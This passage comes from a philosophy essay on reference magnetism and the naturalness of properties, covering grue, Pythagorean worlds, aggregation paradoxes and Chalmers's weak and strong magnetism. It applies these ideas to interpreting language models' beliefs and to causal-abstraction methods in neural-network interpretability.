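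In *Naturalness of Properties and Simplicity of Theories*, Drobňák (2019) doubts that the measure suits the social sciences. An economist who wants to predict house prices has no reason to care how many mentions of mass and charge it takes to define "an interest rate on mortgage". A theory of what Karl or a chatbot believes is surely closer to economics than to particle physics. Not everyone accepts that laws need naturalness, either. Barry Loewer has proposed a version of the best-theory account that explains what makes a theory best without mentioning naturalness, and then counts the properties that figure in the best theory as the natural ones. If Loewer is right, a theory of laws doesn't by itself supply Lewis's measure of eligibility.

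### Green and grue by numbers

To see the measure at work, pretend that green, blue and "early" are perfectly natural, where a thing is early if someone first examines it before 2050. Lewis would not count any of them as perfectly natural, but the pretence keeps the numbers small. Let the language contain "and", "or" and "not", each of which counts as one. The definitions are then:

- grue: (green and early) or (blue and not early)
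- bleen: (blue and early) or (green and not early)

Each definition uses four connectives, and no shorter definition works. Being early makes a green thing grue but prevents a blue thing from being grue, so "early" must appear at least twice, once inside a "not". With "green" and "blue", that makes four occurrences of basic words, which need three connectives to join them, plus the "not".

The standard interpretation of a speaker's words "green" and "blue" assigns them green and blue, for a total of 0. A deviant interpretation assigns them grue and bleen, for a total of 8. If the speaker's usage so far fits both equally well, the lower total favors the standard interpretation.

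Now take Goodman's speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", and let the canonical language have grue, bleen and early as its basic words. The shortest definitions of the colours are then:

- green: (grue and early) or (bleen and not early)
- blue: (bleen and early) or (grue and not early)

| Content | Length if green and blue are basic | Length if grue and bleen are basic |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 4 |
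| Blue | 0 | 4 |
| Grue | 4 | 0 |
| Bleen | 4 | 0 |
| **Total for the standard interpretation** | 0 | 8 |
| **Total for the deviant interpretation** | 8 | 0 |

The ranking has reversed, although the speaker, the emeralds and the rules for counting are all the same.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, also depends on the choice of language. But a program written for one programming language will run in another if a translator of fixed length is put in front of it. The complexities of a string in the two languages therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, however long the string is. Williams mentions Kolmogorov complexity as an alternative to counting connectives, and one might hope that it would make the choice of language harmless.

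It does so only when the differences are large. If one string is simpler than another by more than 2c in the first language, it is also simpler in the second, because each of the two figures can move by at most c. When the gap is smaller, the order may reverse. In the colour example, the translator is a little dictionary that defines two words with four connectives each, so c is roughly 8. A gap would have to exceed 16 to be safe, and the gap between the interpretations is 8. Rivals that fit equally well are often small variations on each other, which is just where the guarantee gives out. There is no upper limit on c either, since somebody can always propose a stranger language. (Simplicity penalties in machine learning inherit the difficulty.)

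Williams imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate, who both think that the right interpretation is the one that best combines fit with short definitions. Sandy writes the definitions in a canonical language whose basic words stand for natural properties, while the basic words of Cate's language stand for permuted versions of those properties, constructed like the permuted "is a city" in the Paris example. In Cate's language, a permuted interpretation of English has the shorter definitions, so by her measure "Paris" might refer to Lyon. Sandy and Cate agree about the truth conditions of every sentence, so a closer look at how people use English won't settle who is right.

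One response, which Williams develops from work by Hartry Field, is that if the rest of science needs only the truth conditions of whole sentences, then theorising about Sandy's kind of reference instead of Cate's is a convention, like driving on the left. Conventions can still be better or worse. A country could have everyone change sides at midday, but that would be needlessly complicated, and Cate's scheme seems needlessly complicated too. But Cate can say the same about Sandy's scheme, and by Cate's count it will be true. To break the symmetry, Williams borrows Sider's claim that it is better to think in terms that match the structure of the world. Someone who accepts that claim has a reason to side with Sandy that does not depend on counting.

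The same goes for Lewis's answer to Goodman. Lewis can say that the world, not the speaker, settles which words are basic, and that "grue" isn't one of them. But the measure then only derives the naturalness of other properties from that of the basic ones. Drobňák makes the point with an esoteric theory on which "energetic vibrations", rather than mass and charge, are fundamental. If we write both theories in the terms of physics, physics is bound to come out as more natural. If we write each in its own terms, we get two lengths that we can't compare, so something other than the measure has to determine the basic vocabulary.

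### Could everyone be talking about numbers?

Suppose that physics does supply the right basic words. The measure might still favour the wrong interpretation, as Williams argued in 2007.

Measuring naturalness by length of definition works fairly well against permuted interpretations. The only general way to specify a permuted predicate is to take the standard definition and add a description of the permutation, so if the standard definition has n symbols, the permuted one has at least n + 1. This is a reasonable argument but not a proof, because the permuted predicate might have a shorter definition that nobody has found. Williams therefore looked for a deviant interpretation that does not start from the standard one.

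The method that made "Vulcan" refer to a teapot provides one, since it works for any consistent theory and any objects, as long as there are enough of them. Williams uses the logician Leon Henkin's version, with numbers as the objects. He applies it to the platitudes that people find too obvious to question, assuming they could all be true together in a world with finitely many things. If n things would be enough, the objects can be the numbers from 0 to n − 1. A finite list then defines each predicate. For example, "is a dog" applies to x if x is 4, or x is 17, or x is 60, and so on. The lists for the whole vocabulary use an enormous but finite number of connectives, m.

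The ordinary interpretation has to define dogs and tables in terms of fundamental physics, which also takes an enormous number of connectives. Nobody knows whether that number is larger or smaller than m, but we can imagine worlds where it is larger. A world could be just like ours down to the quarks, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. The platitudes would be the same there, and so would m, but the definitions of "dog" and "table" would be longer because they would also have to define quarks in terms of the smaller particles. Suppose, for illustration, that m is a million and the ordinary definitions take 600,000 connectives in our world. If the extra level doubles them to 1.2 million, the interpretation in terms of numbers is more eligible. If one extra level isn't enough, we can add more.

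Williams calls these worlds Pythagorean. People in them live as we do and say what we say, yet by Lewis's measure their word "dog" does not apply to dogs. It is hard to believe that the parts of quarks could make such a difference. For all anyone knows about the lengths involved, our own world might be Pythagorean, and then we could not claim to know that we ever talk about dogs.

The argument assumes global descriptivism, the simplified theory that Lewis used against Putnam. On this theory, an interpretation fits if it makes the platitudes true. Williams does not claim to have shown that Lewis's own theory, which starts from conventions and beliefs, has the same problem. That theory may well avoid it, because fit then also depends on what people do, such as Daniels's walk to the fridge in Weatherson's example.

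Drobňák replies that Williams has confused two kinds of independence. The interpretation in terms of numbers *fits* the platitudes whatever the smallest particles are like, but its *naturalness* may still depend on what they are like, since naturalness depends on definitions in fundamental terms. If numbers have no definition in those terms, Drobňák argues, the interpretation has no degree of naturalness and cannot be compared with its rival. If they have one in terms of fundamental mathematical properties, then the naturalness of the two interpretations is measured in different units. If one takes 2,000 connectives in mathematical terms and the other takes 2,500 in physical terms, comparing those figures is like comparing one high jump in centimetres with another in inches.

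That leaves definitions of numbers in terms of physics. Drobňák suggests defining a number by its role in a larger theory that also contains non-mathematical terms, and then defining those terms physically. We might define stress this way, using a biological theory that mentions adrenaline and cortisol. Such definitions are long because each contains the definitions of several other things. Every content in the numerical interpretation would need one, whereas many contents in the ordinary interpretation would not. Drobňák concludes that the ordinary interpretation is probably more natural.

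The first part of this reply is logically correct, but it overlooks that Williams gets m by counting the connectives in the lists. In a note, he also assumes that mathematical words are perfectly natural, or at least have finite definitions that stay the same from world to world. So the dispute is about whether mathematics belongs in the canonical language. If it does, both interpretations use one language, and a connective counts the same in each, just as it does when a definition combines "every" and identity with mass and charge. If it doesn't, Drobňák's long definitions apply, and they may grow along with the ordinary ones as physics gets deeper. His estimate of their length is only a plausible guess.

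The measure can hardly leave out mathematics, because "seven" presumably refers to a number and Lewis wanted addition to count as more natural than quaddition. Drobňák also argues that language exists to represent the world around us, so an interpretation in terms of numbers ignores what language is for. That seems right, but it would be a reason to reject the numerical interpretation regardless of which interpretation had the shorter definitions.

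### What is a shoe, in terms of physics?

The measure is at its best within physics. Before the twentieth century, physicists used the word "mass" in a way that fitted two quantities equally well: rest mass, and a sum of rest mass and kinetic energy. The second takes longer to define. The measure therefore tells us that Newton was talking about rest mass, which is also what physicists now usually mean by the word. (Williams notes that a theory based on causes might give the same result.)

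Most words are not like "mass". Williams admits he has no idea what a definition of shoes, string or sealing wax in microphysical terms would look like. A definition of shoes would have to cover every possible shoe, whether made of leather, wood, rubber or a material nobody has made yet, but exclude a stone that happens to be shaped like a shoe. Shoes have in common roughly what people make them for, so defining them in terms of mass and charge would require first defining people and their purposes in those terms.

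If no finite formula defines the property of being a shoe, that property is infinitely unnatural. So is its permuted counterpart, and adding the description of the permutation makes no difference, because infinity plus one is still infinity. A single such word gives both interpretations an infinite total, so the measure fails to break even the ties it handled best.

Sider is optimistic that the properties we care about have finite definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but he thinks naturalness also depends on things other than length, such as whether a property figures in simple and strong generalisations. Gómez Sánchez objects to length even where it is finite, on the grounds that being in pain is more natural than some properties with strictly simpler definitions. This objection is appealing because creatures in pain seem to have much more in common than a proton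 and a one-kilogram bag of sugar, even though "has a positive charge or a mass of one kilogram" contains a single connective and any physical definition of pain would contain a vast number.

One can answer that a bad ranking of pain against such oddities does no harm unless both are candidates for the meaning of the same word. The candidates for "shoe" might all share the unmanageable part of the definition, and then only the rest would affect their ranking. As in Williams's point about biology, the shared length cancels. This answer helps with grue-like and permuted rivals, provided the shared part is finite, but not with the interpretation in terms of numbers, which shares nothing with the ordinary one.

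### Two repairs

If the problem is that everyday things such as shoes take long definitions in the terms of physics, one repair is to adopt what Williams calls macronaturalism. On this view, perfectly natural properties occur wherever there are laws, causes and real similarities, and so in geology and biology as well as in physics. Jonathan Schaffer has defended a view of this kind. If macronaturalism is right, the canonical language would contain words for kinds of rock and species of animal, and definitions of everyday things would be shorter. The view would also answer the argument from Pythagorean worlds, because if being a dog is perfectly natural, it scores 0 however many levels there are beneath the quarks.

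This view has considerable problems. Biologists, like physicists, have no need for a word for shoes, and it isn't clear how to define artefacts, everyday verbs or words like "cruel" in the language of the sciences. Lewis's followers usually hold that perfectly natural properties can vary independently of each other, but it seems that a perfect physical copy of a dog would have to be a dog. The boundaries of species are vague, so the view also seems to make the basic structure of the world vague. Williams finds it embarrassing that a local problem about meaning should require such large commitments about everything else.

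If the kinds of every science count as basic, those of psychology and linguistics should too, including belief and reference. But Lewis wanted to explain how physical facts determine what Karl thinks, and he could not do so with a measure that already has "believes" among its basic words. A macronaturalist can leave psychology out, but would need a reason that wouldn't also exclude biology.

The other repair drops definitions. Nobody learned that green is more natural than grue by counting connectives, and Williams observes that the judgments behind the whole idea are comparisons of this sort, made far above the level of physics. So perhaps the comparison itself is basic: some properties are more natural than others, and no fact about length explains it. We would then need no physical definition of shoes, and could leave open whether physics has a bottom level at all. (Williams also considers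 using English as the canonical language, which gives up the link to naturalness.)

This second repair is more attractive for the single comparisons that philosophers usually discuss. But an interpreter has to compare whole interpretations, and the ranking of properties may not yield a ranking of interpretations.

### Three words, three interpretations

Williams shows this with a language with only three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human". Interpretations A, B and C each assign a property to each word, and all three fit equally well. For each word, we know how the three assigned properties rank in naturalness.

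| Word | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

Suppose one interpretation is more eligible than another if it does better on more words, and compare three interpretations, A, B and C, on the words "rock", "tree" and "human". A beats B on "rock" and "human", B beats C on "rock" and "tree", and C beats A on "tree" and "human". Each interpretation is less eligible than one of the others, so there is no best one. The same thing can happen in an election when three voters rank three candidates, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

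Definitional length would have solved the problem, because we can add lengths. Suppose that, for "rock", the properties assigned by A, B and C have lengths of 1, 5 and 6, and that the lengths for each of the other two words are 1, 2 and 3 in the order shown. The totals are 6 for A, 9 for B and 9 for C, so A wins. If instead the lengths for "tree" are 1, 5 and 6 in the order shown, and those for each of the other two words are 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 9 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C, so B wins. The table is the same in both cases, so the order alone isn't enough to pick a winner.

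One could look for a cleverer rule than counting words, but Williams wondered whether Arrow's theorem makes one impossible. Arrow proved that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of modest conditions. Two of them plausibly apply here: an interpretation that does better on every word should do better overall, and no single word should dictate the result. Williams was unsure about the others, but he reports that Hansen and Morreau have since argued that a version of the theorem is a problem here. One could also take it as a basic fact that degrees of naturalness have sizes. But the more structure we attribute to naturalness, the less believable it is that naturalness needs no explanation.

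Comparing naturalness word by word, without numbers, is enough when one interpretation does at least as well on every word and better on some, as with green and blue against grue and bleen. It is not enough for the permuted interpretation of "Paris". That interpretation assigns France to the name "Lyon", so if France is a more natural object than Lyon, it does better on that word. With numbers this would not matter, because both interpretations assign the same three objects to the three names, which therefore add the same amount to each total.

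The harder choice between the world reading and the patched text reading of a language model may also require adding up the naturalness of different attitudes, because the two readings attribute different desires as well as different beliefs. The world reading's belief about the capital seems more natural than the text reading's belief. It is much less obvious that wanting to state the truth is more natural than wanting to repeat certain writers. If the text reading had the more natural desire, we would have to know whether that advantage outweighed its disadvantage on belief, and we could not work this out from comparative naturalness.

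If Williams had to take anything of this kind as basic, he would choose the eligibility of whole interpretations. He compares it to accuracy. A belief is true or false, but a person who is 70 per cent confident of something can only be more or less accurate. Similarly, thinkers like us rarely manage to think in perfectly natural terms, and an evaluation of how close we come might apply directly to whole theories, rather than being built from scores for single properties. He doubts that the proposal "will win many friends". It avoids the voting cycle, since there are no separate rankings to combine. But it can't explain why the world reading is more eligible than the text reading, because it treats that difference as basic.

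## Does naturalness only break ties, or can it override the evidence?

The weight given to naturalness matters only when one interpretation fits the evidence better than its rival. Lewis looked for the best balance of fit and eligibility, so on his view naturalness can do more than break ties. A natural interpretation can beat a rival that fits better, in which case naturalness overrides fit, or "trumps" it, as philosophers usually say.

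Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, describes a community that has never learned to tell gold from fool's gold, a similar-looking yellow mineral. Suppose its members have called 1,000 lumps "gold", of which 990 were gold and 10 were fool's gold. They made ten mistakes if their word means gold but none if it means gold or fool's gold, so the second interpretation fits better and there is no tie to break. Sider still finds it plausible that the word means gold, particularly if these people rarely come across fool's gold. Gold is a much more natural category than one that includes both minerals, and it fits nearly everything they say.

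Few philosophers would quarrel with that verdict. They disagree about whether naturalness itself produces it or whether something about the speakers does.

### Could knowledge be justified true belief after all?

On an old account, knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases that seem to refute this. In a similar case, you glance at a clock that reads ten past four, and it is ten past four, but the clock stopped exactly a day ago. You have a justified true belief about the time, yet most people would say you don't know the time. Most epistemologists therefore gave up the account.

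Weatherson (2003) argued in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that philosophers may have been too quick to reject the account of knowledge as justified true belief. On the "use plus naturalness" theory of meaning, which he then held, each counterexample counts against an analysis of knowledge, but it counts less if the case is far-fetched or if we can explain why it misleads us. An analysis is also worse if it has unacceptable general consequences, picks out nothing of theoretical importance, or is complicated. The justified-true-belief account does badly on counterexamples, but it has only three short conditions, and its rivals have grown complicated without escaping counterexamples of their own.

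There are precedents for correcting intuitions in this way. People used to count whales as fish. Gilbert Ryle thought that a morally neutral act, such as scratching one's head, is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's theory implies that the act is voluntary, and that saying so sounds odd only because we seldom have a reason to say it. His theory gives "voluntary" a more natural meaning and explains why Ryle's intuition was tempting.

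Even if everyone started saying that you know the time, Weatherson argues, the word "know" need not have changed its meaning. Natural properties are scarce, so usage can shift a long way before a different one becomes the best candidate. A child who says it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys has a mistaken view about fairness, while one who says it is fair that dreams are purple probably means something else by "fair". Weatherson takes decades of failed analyses of "know" as evidence that no other natural relation lies close to our usage.

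Peter Klein suggested a reply that uses Weatherson's own standard of naturalness. A justified belief may be true for reasons connected with its justification, or it may be true by luck. If these two kinds of case have little in common, "justified true belief" is not a natural category, and the account loses the advantage Weatherson claimed for it. Weatherson found this argument at least initially compelling, and he had only ever called the old account possible, perhaps not likely. He was using Lewis's theory of meaning, but Weinberg notes in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* that Lewis himself named Gettier and Gödel as the two people who may have refuted a philosophical theory conclusively.

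Since Weatherson himself later gave up this theory of meaning except as a shortcut, the case for overriding needs a better example than knowledge.

### Why should words refer to natural things?

Sider makes more ambitious use of the idea that naturalness can override the evidence, applying it to the dispute over whether there are tables or only particles arranged in the shape of tables. Eli Hirsch thinks charity settles this dispute, because ordinary speakers find it obvious that there are tables, and a correct interpretation of English should make what they find obvious come out true.

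Sider, in *Ontological Realism*, answers that one possible meaning of "there is" matches the structure of the world better than any other. If naturalness counts for enough, both philosophers use the words with that meaning, however badly it fits what one of them says, and so they really disagree. Naturalness could then override even the way all ordinary speakers use the words, so that they are all wrong about tables.

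Sider also has a fallback in case naturalness does not count for that much. Philosophers could agree to speak a new language, "Ontologese", in which "there is" has the natural meaning regardless of what ordinary speakers say. In *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese* (2014), Sider wrote that he was "increasingly partial" to this option, which he compares to physicists agreeing to ignore part of the ordinary meaning of "simultaneous" because they care about the structure of time. *Sider's Ontologese introduction instructions* objects that people whose language differed enough from Ontologese could not start speaking it by following his instructions. Even if they could, naturalness would then matter because the speakers intend their word to have a natural meaning, and it would no longer override anything they want to say.

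In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider develops an idea of Williams's to argue that naturalness bears on reference. When a teacher writes a sentence about maiasaurs, a kind of dinosaur, on the board, part of the reason those exact marks appear is that some of them refer to maiasaurs. So reference helps to explain what people do, and a relation has to be reasonably natural to explain anything. Someone could define a function that matches the motions of the planets to past stock prices, but nobody would take it to explain the prices. A relation that pairs "maiasaur" with a random scatter of objects would explain just as little, so it isn't reference.

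The argument makes two assumptions that one could reject. One is that the reference of single words explains something that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not. The other is that explanations in natural terms really are better, which Shamik Dasgupta has challenged. Like Sider, I conclude only that the argument excludes hopelessly gerrymandered interpretations, not that the more natural of two sensible candidates always wins.

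Sider accepts that naturalness can override use for theoretical words such as "mass", which physicists introduced to stand for a basic quantity, but doubts that it can for ordinary words. A community might use "amulet" as we do, but happen to have come across only gold amulets, apart from one silver one. Gold is far more natural than the property of being a small ornament that people wear for protection, and it fits all but one of their uses. Simply balancing naturalness against use would therefore give the absurd result that their word means gold. One could reply that gold doesn't fit their dispositions, because they would call other silver charms amulets too. But Sider thinks similar cases will keep turning up, and borrows one from John Hawthorne. If a physically special line happened to run through the Ural Mountains, that would not make it the border of Europe.

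Sider's argument carries over to AI models if their beliefs help to explain what they do. Explaining a model's answers by the patched 2050 reading would mean using a relation that switches from Paris to Lyon at an arbitrary date, which is a good reason to reject that reading. The text reading involves no such switch, and what people write is a legitimate subject for beliefs, so the argument doesn't decide between the text reading and the world reading.

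### Could Europe be a rectangle?

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, suspects that naturalness affects reference through what speakers believe. People who use the word "gold" take gold to be a natural kind, not just anything yellow and shiny, so naturalness is part of their own theory of gold. On *weak* reference magnetism, naturalness affects reference only in this way. On *strong* reference magnetism, which Chalmers attributes to Lewis, it constrains reference whatever speakers think.

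One reason to prefer the weak version is that naturalness matters more for some words than for others. "Mass" seems to require a natural referent. Naturalness matters less for "weight", which would otherwise presumably refer to mass, and less still for "Canberra". These differences match our attitudes to mass, weight and Canberra. Moreover, philosophers learned that naturalness matters by asking what speakers would say about particular cases. Lewis used such evidence to argue that causation affects reference only through speakers' theories, and Chalmers thinks the same reasoning applies to naturalness.

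Chalmers therefore distinguishes two kinds of fit. *Thin* fit is agreement with the speakers' theory, excluding any role naturalness plays in it, while *thick* fit includes that role. For the community that confuses gold with fool's gold, "gold or fool's gold" has the better thin fit. But suppose its members learned some chemistry and concluded that those ten lumps had never been gold. Then gold has the better thick fit, so naturalness doesn't override thick fit in this case.

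By contrast, when chemists discovered that the name "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, people went on calling both of them jade. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a disjunction, just as "gold or fool's gold" is. If naturalness affected meaning independently of what speakers care about, we would expect it to have pushed "jade" towards one of the minerals. The obvious explanation is that people cared about different things in the cases of gold and jade, which supports Chalmers.

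Naturalness could override thick fit only by overriding speakers' informed and reflective judgments, the ones they would make if they knew the relevant facts, apart from facts about meaning, and thought about them rationally. Chalmers calls the view that it can do this *ultra-strong* reference magnetism. For example, Europe has a very convoluted outline, and a rectangle in roughly the same place would be simpler. On the ultra-strong view, "Europe" might refer to the rectangle, and our beliefs about Europe's borders would be largely wrong.

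Chalmers thinks the view is hardly better if people would agree about the rectangle once they learned the correct theory of reference, since it would still mean that everyone but a few philosophers is badly mistaken about the shape of Europe. He also imagines someone introducing "glub" as a word for octagonal tables. The view would be even more bizarre if naturalness could give "glub" another meaning, but if it could not, then naturalness does not constrain every word.

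Whether Chalmers's view rules out Weatherson's proposal about knowledge depends on what people would conclude after reflection. People can keep an intuition after giving up the belief. For example, Weatherson points out that a principle of Frege's logic still seems true to people who know it is false. If reflective speakers came to accept the simple account of knowledge, even though the stopped clock still seemed to be a counterexample, Chalmers would have no objection. If they would never accept it, or would accept it only because a theory of meaning required it, Weatherson would need the kind of overriding that Chalmers rejects.

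### A tie-breaker with one word to settle

A supporter of strong magnetism can retreat to what Chalmers calls the "no trumping, just tie-breaking" view. As we saw with the teapot and the sparrow, a theory cannot by itself settle what all its words refer to. Naturalness might determine which of the assignments of referents that the theory leaves open is correct, but it would never override what speakers would say on reflection.

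Chalmers thinks this is perhaps the best option left for strong magnetism, but he is suspicious of how neatly the outside constraint would match the role naturalness already plays in speakers' theories. The constraint would also need to fix the reference of only one word, "natural", which it would do because naturalness is itself an extremely natural property. Speakers already think of gold as the *natural* stuff with certain features, so once "natural" refers to naturalness, their theories can settle what the other words refer to. Chalmers finds this picture "aesthetically pleasing" but "certainly odd".

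Showing that a view is odd does not refute it, and the complaint applies only to thinkers who have views about what is natural. Most people think that dogs have beliefs, but a dog has no theory of natural kinds, so its opinion about naturalness cannot break ties between interpretations of it. If something has to break those ties, the outside constraint would have to do it, and it would then settle much more than the meaning of one word.

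Chalmers looks for other outside constraints, such as the part a concept plays in reasoning and, for some of the most basic concepts, consciousness. But he allows that naturalness might help solve Kripke's puzzle about addition. Two people could both be disposed to answer "5" when asked for 65 + 78, even though one means addition and is malfunctioning while the other means quaddition and is working perfectly. Since their dispositions are the same, something else must determine what each of them means. The difference might be that the first person *ought* to have said 143. If we don't want to explain meaning by facts about how people ought to reason, we could say instead that the first person means addition partly because addition is so natural.

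Chalmers calls the resulting view *intermediate* reference magnetism. Naturalness affects reference mostly through speakers' own theories, but it also acts independently of those theories when speakers' dispositions are irrational or don't settle what a term refers to. It can override a judgment caused by a malfunction, but never an informed and reflective one.

### What did Newton mean by "mass"?

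Philosophers who agree that Newton's use of "mass" fitted both rest mass and the sum of rest mass and kinetic energy equally well draw different conclusions about what the word referred to. Williams thinks Newton meant rest mass, but Field concluded in 1973 that the word's reference was indeterminate. Weatherson said in 2003 that both quantities are quite natural and seem equally so, in which case naturalness would not break the tie.

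On Chalmers's approach, we should ask what Newton would have said after learning about relativity. He might have chosen rest mass, perhaps because it is the same for every observer, in which case his own judgment would settle the matter. Or he might have said that he had treated two quantities as one, and then it would be strange to insist that he had meant one of them all along. Either way, the example gives little support to an outside constraint.

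A tie can remain if the candidates are equally natural. When someone dies, people say "Grandpa is gone", but they also say that he is there in the casket. The first remark suggests that a person lasts as long as the mind, and the second that a person lasts as long as the body. Sider argues that both candidates fit our talk about persons equally well and are equally natural, so there is no fact about which is correct.

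### A model that sometimes says "Lyon"

Suppose researchers ask the earlier language model, whose weights no longer change, 10,000 questions about the capital of France in various years. It answers "Paris" 9,700 times, but it answers "Lyon" to all 300 questions about 2050 or later, perhaps because its training text included a popular series of novels in which the government moves there. The 2050 reading fits all 10,000 answers, while the world reading, taken to cover all those years, fits only 9,700.

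If naturalness can override fit, and counts for enough, the model believes that Paris is the capital throughout and made 300 mistakes. Anyone who used this interpretation to predict the model's answers would be wrong on every question about 2050 or later. People who test AI models are often looking for such exceptions, so a rule that dismisses them as mistakes is dangerous.

An engineer who is still gathering evidence can sensibly let naturalness outweigh some of it. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking, on grounds of naturalness, that the world reading is 100 times as probable as the 2050 reading, and then gets a few results that are 20 times as probable on the 2050 reading. The world reading is still favoured by 5 to 1, but further tests can reverse this. A constitutive constraint applies after all the facts are in, so if it overrides the 300 answers, no later test can correct it.

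Using naturalness only to break ties avoids this danger, but the readings that researchers compare in practice will rarely tie. It does rule out permuted interpretations and the patched 2050 reading, because philosophers constructed them to fit exactly as well as their rivals. But if one reading agrees with 9,731 answers and another with 9,728, researchers must choose the first, however contrived it is.

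Naturalness could decide near-ties as well as exact ties, but the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose interpretations A, B and C score 100, 97 and 94 for fit, and C is the most natural and A the least. If naturalness decides whenever two scores differ by less than 4, C beats B and B beats A, but A beats C because their scores are 6 apart. Choosing the most natural interpretation among those that score less than 4 below the best fit avoids the circle, and B wins. But someone still has to choose the margin, and any margin allows naturalness to override small differences in fit.

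### What would a model say on reflection?

Chalmers's test is a better way to decide whether the 300 answers are slips. Researchers could tell the model that the novels are fiction and that France has no plan to move its capital, let it reason about this, and ask again. If it stops answering "Lyon", the case resembles fool's gold, and the world reading may have the better thick fit. If it still answers "Lyon" after reasoning, the case resembles the border of Europe, and naturalness should not override the answer.

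Chalmers had human speakers in mind, and it is less clear what counts as a model's informed and reflective judgment. The same model may reach different verdicts in differently worded conversations. People waver too, but they can usually remember their earlier verdicts and try to reconcile them. A model with fixed weights and no stored memory can't do this across conversations, so the researchers would have to choose which conversations count. Retraining the model on the relevant facts might produce a steadier verdict, but it could also change what the model means, and the verdict would then be evidence about the retrained model instead of the original.

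A model may also repeat human reflections from its training text. That text contains many statements that fool's gold isn't gold, so the model's agreement shows little about how it would classify things itself. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a word, applying it to twenty samples of an imaginary substance, and then revealing that two of the samples have a different composition. If the model stops applying the word to those two, it is using the word as a name for a natural kind. If it keeps applying the word to all twenty, it is using the word more like "jade".

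Even then, researchers have to decide which verdicts are rational. If they dismiss an answer as irrational because it is unnatural, they have assumed what they set out to test. They need an independent sign of malfunction, such as a contradiction that the model corrects when they point it out.

No verdict of this kind can exclude the patched 2050 reading. If the model is asked whether its answers about 2060 concern the same city as its answers about today, it may say yes, but an interpreter can reinterpret "the same city" along with "Paris". Reflective judgments can show that some answers were slips, but they are themselves made of words, so exact ties between interpretations extend to them.

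Many neural networks produce no sentences. Consider a small network that gives correct sums for numbers below 100 and wrong answers for larger ones. It has no theory of addition and nothing we could call a reflective judgment, so weak magnetism gives no reason to say that it adds badly rather than computes some other function well. Intermediate magnetism might favour addition. But researchers can also examine the network's internals for the procedure that produces its answers.

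## Can many algorithms be read into the same neural network?

Researchers who look inside a neural network hope to find the algorithm that produces its answers. But by the tests they now use, several incompatible algorithms can perfectly match what goes on inside the same network. If the rules for what counts as a match are loose enough, any algorithm that gives the same answers can match. Many ties between interpretations would disappear if only one algorithm did.

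### Swapping numbers between two runs

Suppose a task has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match (a = b and c = d) or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses as its main example a version with pictures that psychologists have given to young children and chimpanzees. An obvious algorithm has two inner variables, FIRST, which records whether the first pair matches, and SECOND, which records whether the second pair does. It answers "yes" if the two variables are equal.

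Let p be 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and let q be the same for the second pair. Suppose training has produced a network with two activations in its middle layer, u = p + q and v = p − q, and the network answers yes whenever v is 0. Neither activation corresponds to FIRST or SECOND, but a researcher can recover both with an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of an algorithm. Here the map is p = (u + v)/2 and q = (u − v)/2.

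The researcher tests the match with an interchange intervention, which involves running the network on two inputs and transplanting part of what it computed for one into its run on the other. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, and the researcher transplants p, the network's counterpart of FIRST.

| Run | u | v | p | q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
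| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, with p from the other run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The algorithm predicts this "no", because after the swap the first pair counts as different and the second as matching. If the researcher had copied u or v across without the map, the network would still have output "yes".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. At 100 per cent, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map, so changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes inside the network. This is harder to achieve than matching outputs, because the algorithm also has to match the network when someone changes the intermediate steps. Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they pick a type of map, train it until the answers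 agree as often as possible, and then measure its accuracy on fresh examples.

### A map for any algorithm

What counts as a map turns out to matter enormously. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function will do, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. (A network that adds does not thereby play chess, because the two tasks call for different answers.) The proof makes four further assumptions:

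- Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

The proof does not apply to the imaginary network above because that network loses too much information about its inputs: 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 produce the same activations. Real networks tend to keep more of this information. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, almost surely gives different inputs different activations if it has random weights and unlimited numerical precision.

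The proof begins by giving the activations new coordinates. There are far more real numbers than possible inputs, so the map can use coordinates that each identify, on their own, the whole set of activations and therefore the input. The input determines the value of every variable in any algorithm, so it doesn't matter which coordinate the map assigns to which variable.

An interchange intervention then combines coordinates from different runs into mixtures that no ordinary run produces. Nothing so far determines which activations such a mixture translates back into, so the proof can choose them. For each mixture, some activations lead to the algorithm's answer, by assumption, and infinitely many of these are still unused, so the proof picks one. Repeating this layer by layer gives a map under which the network always does what the algorithm predicts, because the map is in effect an infinite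 lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers.

Sutter and colleagues trained good approximations of such maps. They used sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The networks were small open language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. With a flexible enough map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models of every size before the models had any training, when their weights were still random.

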